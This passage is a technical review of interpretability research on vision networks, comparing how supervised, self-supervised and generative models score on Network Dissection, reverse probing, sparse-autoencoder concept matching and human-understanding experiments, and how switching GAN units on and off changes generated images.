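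The hypothesis is plausible, and the missing colour detectors fit it well. The general shortage of object detectors is weaker evidence. It could mean that the self-supervised tasks didn't require recognising objects, but it could also mean that these networks hadn't learned very much. When Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the networks' representations, those from self-supervised networks gave much lower accuracy on three other datasets. Across all the networks, accuracy rose with the number of object detectors.

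The scoring also puts self-supervised networks at a disadvantage. It counts unique concepts, and Broden has 584 object classes but only 47 textures, so a network that specialises in textures soon runs out of new concepts to match. However, raters rejected most of the texture labels they saw, so some of the texture detectors may not detect textures.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to write captions for photographs, and it developed many object detectors. Captions name objects without using a fixed list of categories, so training on human language may be enough to produce object detectors. This network had a different architecture from the AlexNets, so it is hard to say how much the captions contributed.

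### Contrastive networks

By 2021, contrastive learning had made self-supervised networks much better, and the gap in detectors between them and classifiers looked different. *UniMoCo* (2021) describes a contrastive method that can use labels for any share of the training images. Two images with the same label count as a match, as do two crops of one image. All the networks compared were ResNet-50s.

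The version without labels had more detectors in total than a standard classifier trained on all the labels, and adding labels to the contrastive method generally raised the total further. The number of unique detectors, which is the usual score, showed no clear trend and was highest when 10% of the images had labels. *UniMoCo* concludes that supervision is not a determining factor for unique detectors. This is one method on one architecture, but it shows that the AlexNet result does not hold for self-supervision in general. It also suggests that labels and the training method affect the total number of detectors separately, which the earlier comparison could not distinguish.

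Two networks can have similar numbers of units that match named concepts, yet those units can respond to different things. *Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability* (You, 2021), a master's thesis at MIT, dissected a contrastive network and an equivalent classifier. Units in the contrastive network tended to match part of an object, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person, while units in the classifier tended to match the whole object. The contrastive network's representations were also less sparse and transferred better to fine-grained classification.

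It is unclear whether the contrastive loss should favour units for parts or for whole objects. Two crops of one image might show different halves of a dog, and matching them could favour units for the whole animal. But details help to distinguish that dog from the other images, which could favour units for parts.

Network Dissection would largely miss the difference. If a unit fired on exactly the top half of every dog, its IoU with "dog" would be 0.5, far above the cut-off, so it would count as a dog detector. A second unit that fired on the bottom half would also count, but together they would add only one to the count of unique detectors. This might partly explain why the contrastive networks in *UniMoCo* did better on total detectors than on unique ones.

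### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are labelled in the Broden dataset. Zhou and colleagues mention two that it could miss, "the corner of a room", which has no simple name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is so specific that a unit detecting it would score badly on "chair". In the place classifier, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk", but people had described it as "horizontal lines".

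The concepts missing from Broden probably lower the scores of self-supervised networks more than those of classifiers. Broden's concepts come from datasets of things that people chose to label, and classifiers learn from similar labels. If a self-supervised network had a unit that consistently detected the shaded side of objects, for example, the unit wouldn't count towards the network's score because Broden has no matching label.

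One remedy is to describe concepts in words instead of marking them in images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares each unit with short texts such as "an image of a close-up of [concept]" and discards units that match none of them well enough. Anyone can extend the list of concepts by typing a new phrase. The paper found a group of units that respond to Chinese text, a well-known spurious pattern in ImageNet photographs. However, the result now depends on the model that compares units with texts, and that model also fails to recognize some concepts.

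*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also uses Broden and the 0.04 cut-off, but applies them to a set of learned directions in a layer's space instead of to individual units. In a ResNet-18, 407 directions passed the cut-off, and they covered 269 concepts: 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures, 11 parts, 4 materials and 1 colour. The low colour count may reflect the cut-off as much as the network, since the cut-off is much harder to reach for colours.

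### Reverse probing

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, ask whether a network groups images in a way that makes sense to people. They freeze the network, compute its representation of every ImageNet training image, and sort the images into 1,000 clusters by the distance between their representations. Each image's labels are its ImageNet category and the outputs of existing classifiers for other objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and photographic style. They then train a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its labels, whereas an ordinary linear probe predicts labels from the representation.

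The score estimates how much information the labels and the clusters share:

information = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. With 1,024 equally common clusters, identifying an image's cluster would take 10 bits. If the labels narrowed this down to eight equally likely clusters, 3 bits would remain, so the shared information would be 7 bits. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly, so Laina and colleagues use the linear model's cross-entropy on images it hasn't trained on. On average, this can only overstate the uncertainty and therefore understate the shared information. They then normalise the score so that a perfect match is 100.

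Reverse probing can find combinations of concepts that ordinary probes miss. For example, a layer might form four tight clusters: red squares at (0, 0), blue squares at (0, 1), blue circles at (1, 0) and red circles at (1, 1). No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour does no better than guessing. But colour and shape together identify each cluster exactly, so the reverse probe gets a perfect score. Rotating the layer doesn't change this score, because it leaves all the distances unchanged.

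Scores for self-supervised networks mostly rose with their accuracy on linear probes for ImageNet categories, but there were exceptions.

| Network | Architecture | Linear probe accuracy (%) | Reverse probing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCHi, 200 epochs | ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| PCL-v2 | ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| OBoW | ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| MoCo v3 | ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
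| Classifier | ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 |
| MoCo v3 | Vision transformer | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| DINO | Vision transformer | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Classifier | Vision transformer | – | 94.4 |

MoCHi and PCL-v2 perform equally well on the linear probe, but PCL-v2 scores 3.6 points higher on the reverse probe. PCL-v2 groups images into clusters during training, and Laina and colleagues find that such methods generally do better on the reverse probe than expected from their linear accuracy. This may be partly because the reverse probe also depends on clusters. Among the ResNet-50s, DINO has the best linear accuracy in the table but scores lower than MoCo v3 and OBoW on the reverse probe. Both self-supervised methods score much higher on the reverse probe with a vision transformer, and the gain is larger than expected from the change in linear accuracy.

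Classifiers score well above self-supervised networks, but the comparison favors them. The probe uses the images they trained on, and its labels include the 1,000 ImageNet categories they learned to predict. If a classifier maps all the images in a category to nearly the same point, as neural collapse predicts, sorting the images into 1,000 clusters will roughly reproduce the categories. A score of 94.4 may therefore show little more than that the training worked. Laina and colleagues also ran the test on photographs of places without the ImageNet labels, and four self-supervised networks ranked in roughly the same order. That test included no classifier, so the size of any lead on other concepts remains open.

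The results show more clearly how self-supervised networks have changed. For the older MoCo v1, the ImageNet categories alone gave a score of 47.7. Adding scene labels raised it by 2.9 points, materials by 2.9 and textures by 1.0. For MoCo v3, the categories alone gave 67.7. Scenes and materials added only 0.3 and 0.2 points, and textures lowered the score slightly. MoCo v3, the better network, was trained without labels, yet it grouped images more closely by ImageNet category and less by lower-level properties than MoCo v1 did. In this respect it is quite unlike the texture-heavy AlexNets. However, ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, so the choice of training images may have provided some of the information that labels would have.

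Even a list of this size omits some concepts. MoCo v2 had two clusters that both matched the category "French horn", and the probe distinguished them much better once its labels included people. Some of the pictures showed someone with the horn. If the list had contained only the ImageNet categories, the split between the two clusters would have looked arbitrary.

### Scoring sparse autoencoder features

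Researchers now often study image networks using the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space, so rotating that space should in principle rotate the features without otherwise changing them. The results therefore depend much less on the individual units, and researchers can still compare the features with human annotations.

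*ConceptScope* (2025) does this like Network Dissection, treating the places where a feature is active as an outline of the concept. On ADE20K, one of the datasets in Broden, the average score hardly varied between four autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. *ESSI* (2026) takes the share of all activation that a feature accounts for inside the concept's regions and subtracts its share inside the regions of other concepts, so a feature that is equally prominent everywhere scores zero. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests how well one feature, or five, can pick out the images of a category, without using outlines. Its six datasets include objects, scenes, 47 textures and seven facial emotions.

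To examine the matching itself more closely, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 and compared the features with 312 annotated attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and with 80 kinds of everyday object. They scored each match by F1, which combines precision (the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute) with recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature). If we count pixels instead of images, the grass unit from earlier has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.16.

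Because an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, Klotz and colleagues also match each attribute to a group of up to three features. They add one feature at a time, choosing each to cover what the others have missed. Groups consistently matched attributes better than single features did, but they still fell well short of linear probes on the same representations. The dictionaries therefore isolated only part of the attribute information that the probes recovered.

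Larger dictionaries match more attributes by accident. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained autoencoder's score rises steadily with the size of its dictionary, so they subtract that score from the trained autoencoder's. They also checked three measures common in earlier work. One barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, another failed to distinguish them on the bird data, and the third gave the untrained ones higher scores.

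A feature can also match an annotated concept because it detects something that often appears with that concept. One feature matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one of them had no visible ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object is removed from one image. A feature that represents the attribute or object should switch on or off with it.

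With one common type of autoencoder on CLIP, the match with the bird annotations kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. This suggests that a better match does not always mean a better feature. Network Dissection does not test how its detectors respond to edits, so the same doubt applies to them, in classifiers as much as in other networks.

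The annotations can be at fault. A group of features matched to orange upper parts picked out four orange birds, but three of them lacked that label because their orange was on the underside. The features tracked the colour correctly but not its location.

Klotz and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 but did not test a classifier. The two models were fairly similar on everyday objects. Single DINOv2 features matched bird attributes poorly at every dictionary size and gained more from grouping than CLIP features did. Which model had the higher peak score depended on the type of autoencoder. The CLIP network was also much larger than the DINOv2 network, so these results are weak evidence about whether training on captions helps.

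Adding one would raise the same difficulty as reverse probing, because a network trained on labels may represent the labelled categories better. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) suggests a way to allow for this. It finds the best feature for each annotated category, then normalises that feature's F1 score by that of a linear probe on the same representation. If both scores are low, the network may not represent the category in a usable form. If only the feature's score is low, the information is present but no single feature isolates it.

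## Can people understand self-supervised features as well as classifier features?

Researchers measure how well people understand a unit or feature by showing them examples of what activates it and then testing what they have learned. A match with an annotated concept doesn't establish whether people understand the feature. In the most direct comparison so far, people understood the features of a supervised vision transformer better than those of four self-supervised and language-supervised models of the same size. But the lead over two of those models was modest, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the training data. None of the experiments with people included a generative model.

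### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that later experiments adapted. A participant studies images that activate a unit very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then picks which of two new photographs should activate it strongly. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

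The network was InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were natural photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit. With no examples, accuracy was close to chance. Participants with experience of such networks did no better than those without. Borowski and colleagues chose the new photographs from among the most extreme in the collection to test how well people could do under the best conditions.

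In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave online workers a similar task for nine models. They tested 767 units, about 84 per model, and 30 people judged each unit. When the examples were natural photographs, workers answered correctly around 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No newer model was easier to understand than InceptionV1.

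None of the nine models was self-supervised, but two were CLIP networks, each with a counterpart of similar architecture trained on ImageNet labels. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of the models. They designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Later layers of the CLIP networks were clearly easier to understand than early ones, a trend that was much weaker in the ImageNet counterparts. An average over all layers could hide this difference.

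A score of 80% also overstates how well people understand a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for a ResNet-50 classifier and its CLIP counterpart, drawing the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply. Participants could recognise the most extreme cases but had a poor idea of how the unit responded to other images.

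### Right answers without understanding

Participants can sometimes find the answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating examples show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph must be the answer.

Colin and colleagues measured how much this matters for two of the nine models. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the task measured only understanding, participants should have been right half the time with these examples. They were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

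The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so their order reverses. This reversal depends on correcting by subtraction. As a share of the maximum possible gain (40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32), the gains are 57.5% and 56.9%, practically a tie. With either correction, the original scores cannot be used to rank the two models, because the baselines differ by more than the scores do. Both models are classifiers, and the baselines for the CLIP networks are unknown.

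The same weakness affects an automated version of the task from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. It replaces the participant with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ( α [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) ] )

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the new photographs with strong and weak activation, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the corresponding sets of examples. The function s gives the average similarity between a photograph and a set, α is a constant fitted to human answers, and σ turns the result into a probability. If E⁺ is uninformative, the two terms that contain it roughly cancel, leaving s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). This difference is positive whenever q⁻ looks more like the weak examples than q⁺ does, so the formula can also identify the strong photograph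 by elimination, using only the weak examples.

This automated score correlates closely with human performance (0.98 across models and 0.80 across units). When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied it to 835 models, the more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. But all 835 were trained at least partly on ImageNet labels, so the analysis doesn't cover purely self-supervised networks.

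### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no second image to eliminate. In one, people point to where a feature will fire, and in the other they describe the feature. The study covers six vision transformers: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and two supervised models, ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-S is smaller than the other five.

The experiment uses SAE features from each model's final representation instead of single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*, had already compared single neurons with dictionary features in experiments with people. Its revised version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), argues that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons. Colin and colleagues add that studying only neurons can hide differences between models, since superposition affects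 some models more than others.

To compare features that do similar jobs, Colin and colleagues trained a linear probe for ImageNet categories on each network. They estimated each feature's contribution to a prediction by multiplying its value by the rate at which the prediction changes with that value (the gradient). They then took one random photograph from each of 559 broader classes that cover the ImageNet labels and kept the three features that contributed most to each photograph's prediction. They excluded features that were active on more than 10% of patches.

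This gave 1,677 trials per model. The same feature could be among the top three for several photographs, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. Earlier studies had tested far fewer features and collected many judgements of each. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, 60 neurons gave almost the same average as all 80, but using fewer images and trials per neuron made the estimate less stable. Colin and colleagues therefore put their resources into testing more features.

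For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature's activation changes.

In the pointing task, participants clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. Let p be the percentile of the clicked spot among all pixels in that photograph's heatmap, and p_μ the percentile of the heatmap's average value. The score, called localizability, is

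s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose the average value is at percentile 0.60. A click at percentile 0.90 scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30/0.40, or 0.875, and a click at percentile 0.30 scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but strictly it is the score for clicking on a spot with average activation. Someone who clicked uniformly at random would average 0.75 − 0.5 × p_μ, which is 0.45 in this example and would be 0.30 if p_μ were 0.90. A high p_μ means that only a small part of the heatmap is above average, so the formula lowers scores somewhat for features that fire in small regions. People still found such features easier to locate, so this penalty probably doesn't explain the results.

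However, people don't click at random and may tend to click on the main object, which would raise the score of any feature that fires there. A control with uninformative examples, like the one for the older task, would measure this effect.

In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This task used about 300 features per model, sampled evenly across the range of localizability scores. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with a CLIP model, between the description and small crops around the point where the feature fires most strongly in each of the nine photographs. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a separate language model.

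About 440 people took part online. The analysis uses roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks on their practice trials, attention and completion time. The table gives each model's median scores, with localizability out of 100.

| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
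| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Language-supervised | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Language-supervised | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four other models of its size on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are larger than they look, because the scores only range from 0.13 to 0.35 and descriptions paired with images of other features average 0.19. ViT-B's margin above that average is about a third larger than SigLIP's.

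Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 ranked last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations. Researchers who look through examples of these features, or readers who see a few in a paper, could easily think they understand them when they don't.

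### Locality, human similarity and performance

Colin and colleagues looked for other properties of the models that might predict these scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of activations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
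| Coarse human similarity (THINGS data) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse human similarity (Levels data) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine human similarity (Levels data) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine human similarity (NIGHTS data) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation accuracy | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches by object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

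Locality is the degree to which a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. The measure is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x is the heatmap, n is its number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of its values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 0, 0, 0) has H = 1, (1, 1, 1, 1) has H = 0, and (1, 1, 0, 0) has H = 0.59. The positions of the pixels make no difference, so two bright pixels at opposite corners give the same value as two side by side. To allow for this, Colin and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps compress as image files, since grouped activations compress better. More compressible heatmaps went with higher scores on all three measures, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

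Local features are plausibly easier for people to understand. A feature that fires on one part of an object gives them a specific thing to look at, while one that fires across half the scene leaves them to guess what the active regions have in common. DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features, and DINOv3 scores 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

But part of the correlation may come from how the tasks work. The same kind of heatmap is used to measure locality, give participants hints and determine the correct answer in the pointing task. The crops used for plausibility also favor small features, because a crop can contain the whole feature. Agreement isn't scored with heatmaps, so its correlation of 0.82 is probably the fairest evidence, although participants still saw the heatmaps.

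Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units in 2023 and found no reliable relationship between how localised a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. They used a different task, and units rather than SAE features, so the results don't strictly conflict. But a correlation across six model averages may not hold across the features within a model. Colin and colleagues tested hundreds of features in each model, and a correlation across those features would be more convincing.

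Models tended to have more understandable features when they agreed with people about coarse similarity, which concerns broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Agreement about fine similarity, which concerns differences within a category, such as between two species of butterfly, didn't seem to matter. Colin and colleagues suggest that features are easier to understand when the model groups things as people do. But only the THINGS results are statistically significant.

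They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish this. With that sample, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.81 to be significant, so the −0.77 between segmentation accuracy and plausibility narrowly misses. All six correlations with ImageNet and segmentation accuracy are negative, which fits the negative trend across the 835 models. A moderate trade-off is therefore still possible. The positive findings also need caution, because the paper reports about thirty correlations of this kind, and locality and coarse similarity may be correlated with each other in these models.

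### Does the objective explain the gap?

The claim that supervised features are easier to understand depends heavily on ViT-B, the only supervised model of the same size as the others. On localizability, ViT-S, which is also supervised, scores less than one point above CLIP and DINOv3. ViT-B scores 5.7 points above ViT-S, nearly as large a gap as the 6.3 points between ViT-B and CLIP. Models with similar objectives differ even more, by 8.6 points for the two DINO models and 8.3 for CLIP and SigLIP. The reported significance tests show that the features of these particular models differ, but not how much retraining each model would change the scores.

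Colin and colleagues argue that neither self-supervision nor language supervision causes the gap, because it appears with both. They attribute it to what they call foundation-style pretraining, and suggest that these models may have learned useful features that people can't easily understand. This is possible, but the two objectives could also each make features harder to understand in different ways. The models also learned from different sets of images, which Colin and colleagues acknowledge may matter, so a fair test of the objective would hold the training data constant.

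The experiment also uses ImageNet both to train the autoencoders and to select features, choosing those most important for predicting ImageNet categories. That is reasonable for studying why a model classifies a picture as a traffic light. But DINOv2 may have clearer features that matter more for other tasks, such as judging depth, and this procedure would tend to miss them.

Testing only the final representation could favour the supervised models too. In a classifier, this layer comes just before the category prediction, and neural collapse would draw its representations towards one point per category. Its features may therefore be close to detectors for whole ImageNet categories, which people can easily name and find in a photograph. The final layers of DINOv2 and CLIP were trained for different objectives. ViT-B's lead might therefore be smaller in earlier layers.

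CLIP was used to score plausibility and was also one of the tested models, so the scores could have favored it. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models. The two supervised transformers always took the top two places, and SigLIP always came last, even when it was used for the scoring. Changing the crop size didn't change the ranking. The agreement scores, which don't involve CLIP, were also highest for the supervised models. All image-text models could still share a bias. For example, they may match the name of a whole object more easily than a description of a texture.

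The pointing results depend more on the method. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, which, like RISE, alters the image and observes the effect. ViT-B still led with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv3 scored 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, both above ViT-S at 69.2. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order is the same, and DINOv2 and SigLIP remain at the bottom. RISE may be the fairer standard because participants had studied RISE heatmaps, but ViT-B's lead depends so much on the heatmap method that it is weak evidence that people understand its features better than those of DINOv3 or CLIP.

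The autoencoders are a less likely explanation. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start changes some of its features, and the share that reappeared ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. When Colin and colleagues kept only the features that reappeared, no model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead of the other four. The supervised models also had no advantage in reconstruction, since the autoencoders for DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP reconstructed activations more accurately than theirs did.

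The study also covers only part of self-supervised learning. It includes DINOv2 and DINOv3, which belong to one family, but no purely contrastive image model such as SimCLR and no masked autoencoder, whose patch-level objective might produce more local features.

### Later tests with automated scores

Automated scores let researchers compare more models, but the results so far don't clearly confirm that supervised features are easier to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* introduces computed measures of how clear and how polysemantic a unit's examples appear, and checks them against human judgements. Common pre-trained models differed strongly on these measures, with vision transformers and smaller, weaker convolutional networks usually scoring lower than the others. Because architecture can matter a good deal, it makes sense to compare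 training objectives within one architecture, as Colin and colleagues did.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) come closer to a replication in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and used language models in place of human participants. An image-captioning model described each square of a 4 × 4 grid over each image. A language model was given the captions and a feature's activations for five images. It proposed a concept, then used that concept to predict the feature's activations in ten other images from their captions alone. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which fell to about zero when the captions were shuffled as a control.

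Chiaburu and colleagues tested three types of autoencoder on three image collections. The supervised transformer scored highest in only one of the nine combinations and lowest in six. All six involved autoencoders that were not very sparse, with about 20% or 50% of their features active at once, compared with 0.5% in the study by Colin and colleagues. The third type is more comparable, with 0.8% active. With this type, on a subset of ImageNet, the supervised transformer scored 0.42, DINOv2 scored 0.43 and SigLIP scored 0.32. SigLIP's low score agrees with the human results, but the near tie between the supervised transformer and DINOv2 does not.

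In the same study, Chiaburu and colleagues also scored how similar a feature's most activating images are, and the supervised transformer ranked first in all nine combinations. That result is hard to interpret because they judged similarity with a different network for each model.

The study can't overturn the results from human participants, because its DINOv2 model was smaller than the other two and captions lose visual detail that a person would notice. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the automated score with human answers, but their survey had only 16 participants and covered only two features. The correlation over the 14 images they could use was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

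## Do image generators have units for objects, and do those units control what is drawn?

Most of what researchers know about single units in image generators comes from GANs studied between 2018 and 2021. Those GANs had many units that matched objects. Switching off 20 units that matched an object often removed much of it from the generated pictures, though some objects only shrank. Switching units on added objects only in places that suited them. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs, so these studies are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for comparison with classifiers because they tested how units affect the picture as well as which objects they match.

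### Dissecting a network that has no input photograph

Network Dissection needs labelled photographs as input, but a GAN's generator starts from a list of random numbers, the latent code z, and turns it into an image x. If r is the representation at one layer, then

r = h(z)

x = f(r)

where h stands for the layers up to that point and f for the rest. A unit in r fires before the image exists, so it can't be detecting anything in the image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, therefore compare each unit with the finished image. They generate an image and label its pixels with a segmentation network, which recognises 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials. They then calculate the unit's IoU with each labelled region, much as before.

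The network computes the whole image from r, so r must contain information about every visible object. The open question is whether a small group of units carries the information about a given object.

Network Dissection gives each unit a single threshold, while *GAN Dissection* chooses one for each pair of unit and concept, to make the unit's firing as informative as possible about the concept. This lets a unit fire on more of the image when the object is large or common, which allows much higher scores. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, but this can't be compared with scores from Network Dissection.

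The networks were Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one type of scene. In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The objects were typical of the scene each generator was trained to draw. A kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for a person's head and body.

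Small changes in training also affected how many different concepts matched units in the generator. The number rose by more than 40% when the discriminator received a statistic about how varied each batch of images was. Someone comparing one GAN with one classifier could easily mistake such an effect for an effect of the objective.

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with people. Online workers described each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator, and for 201 units, at least half of the workers used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. It gave no confident label to the other 47, nearly a quarter of the 201. One of these fired on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, which the segmentation network has no label for.

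### Switching units off and on

A unit that matches trees may not cause the generator to draw them. To test this, Bau and colleagues changed some of the values in r and let the remaining layers finish the image. They switched units off by setting them to zero, and switched them on by setting each to its average value where the object is present. The average causal effect of a set of units on an object class c is

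δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over images and locations. Dividing by the object's usual share of the pixels makes rare and common objects comparable. Suppose trees usually cover 10% of the pixels, but 30% with the units on and 4% with them off. The effect is 0.26, or 2.6 after dividing by 10%. Units that raised the share to 36% but removed no trees when switched off would get the same score, so it helps to look at removal separately.

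Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. The method therefore gives each unit a number α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly to intervene on it, and adjusts all these numbers together to maximise

δ − λ‖α‖

The second term favours small sets, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from the units' IoU scores, and the final set is the 20 units with the highest α.

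In the conference-room generator, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and less dense but rarely disappeared. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when the scene nearly always contains them, as a conference room contains chairs. This is plausible, but the 20-unit limit may also contribute. In layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so switching off 20 of them would leave 45.

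In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) switched on 20 door units at one location in a church picture and found that the result depended on the surroundings. Doors appeared most readily where there was already a window, and not at all in the sky or on trees. When a door did appear, its size, material and style suited the building. The same change at layer 4 affected later layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can cancel a door that doesn't fit its context, but they don't know how. The door units therefore make a door more likely, but they don't alone determine whether one appears.

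In another experiment, which did not depend on the segmentation network, Bau and colleagues looked at the images that activated each unit most, picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws, and switched them off. People preferred the altered images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when 20 random units were switched off. This is good evidence that small sets of units can have specific effects, at least on flaws.

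### A scene classifier and a GAN under one method

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the same segmentation network to a VGG-16 classifier trained on 365 types of scene and a GAN that generated kitchens. In both networks, a unit counted as firing where its activation was in its top 1%, and the IoU cut-off was again 0.04. The table shows the matches in each network's best layer for objects (for the GAN, objects and parts together). Both layers have 512 units.

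| Type of concept | Scene classifier, last convolutional layer | Kitchen GAN, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 51 | 19 |
| Parts | 22 | 41 |
| Materials | 12 | 1 |
| Colours | 8 | 6 |

The classifier's figures are numbers of different concepts, while the paper describes the GAN's as numbers of units, several of which may match the same concept. Even if both were numbers of concepts, the difference between 51 and 19 would be weak evidence about the training objectives, because kitchens contain far fewer kinds of object than 365 types of scene do. The architectures also differ, and the classifier's units were tested on photographs while the GAN's were tested on images it generated.

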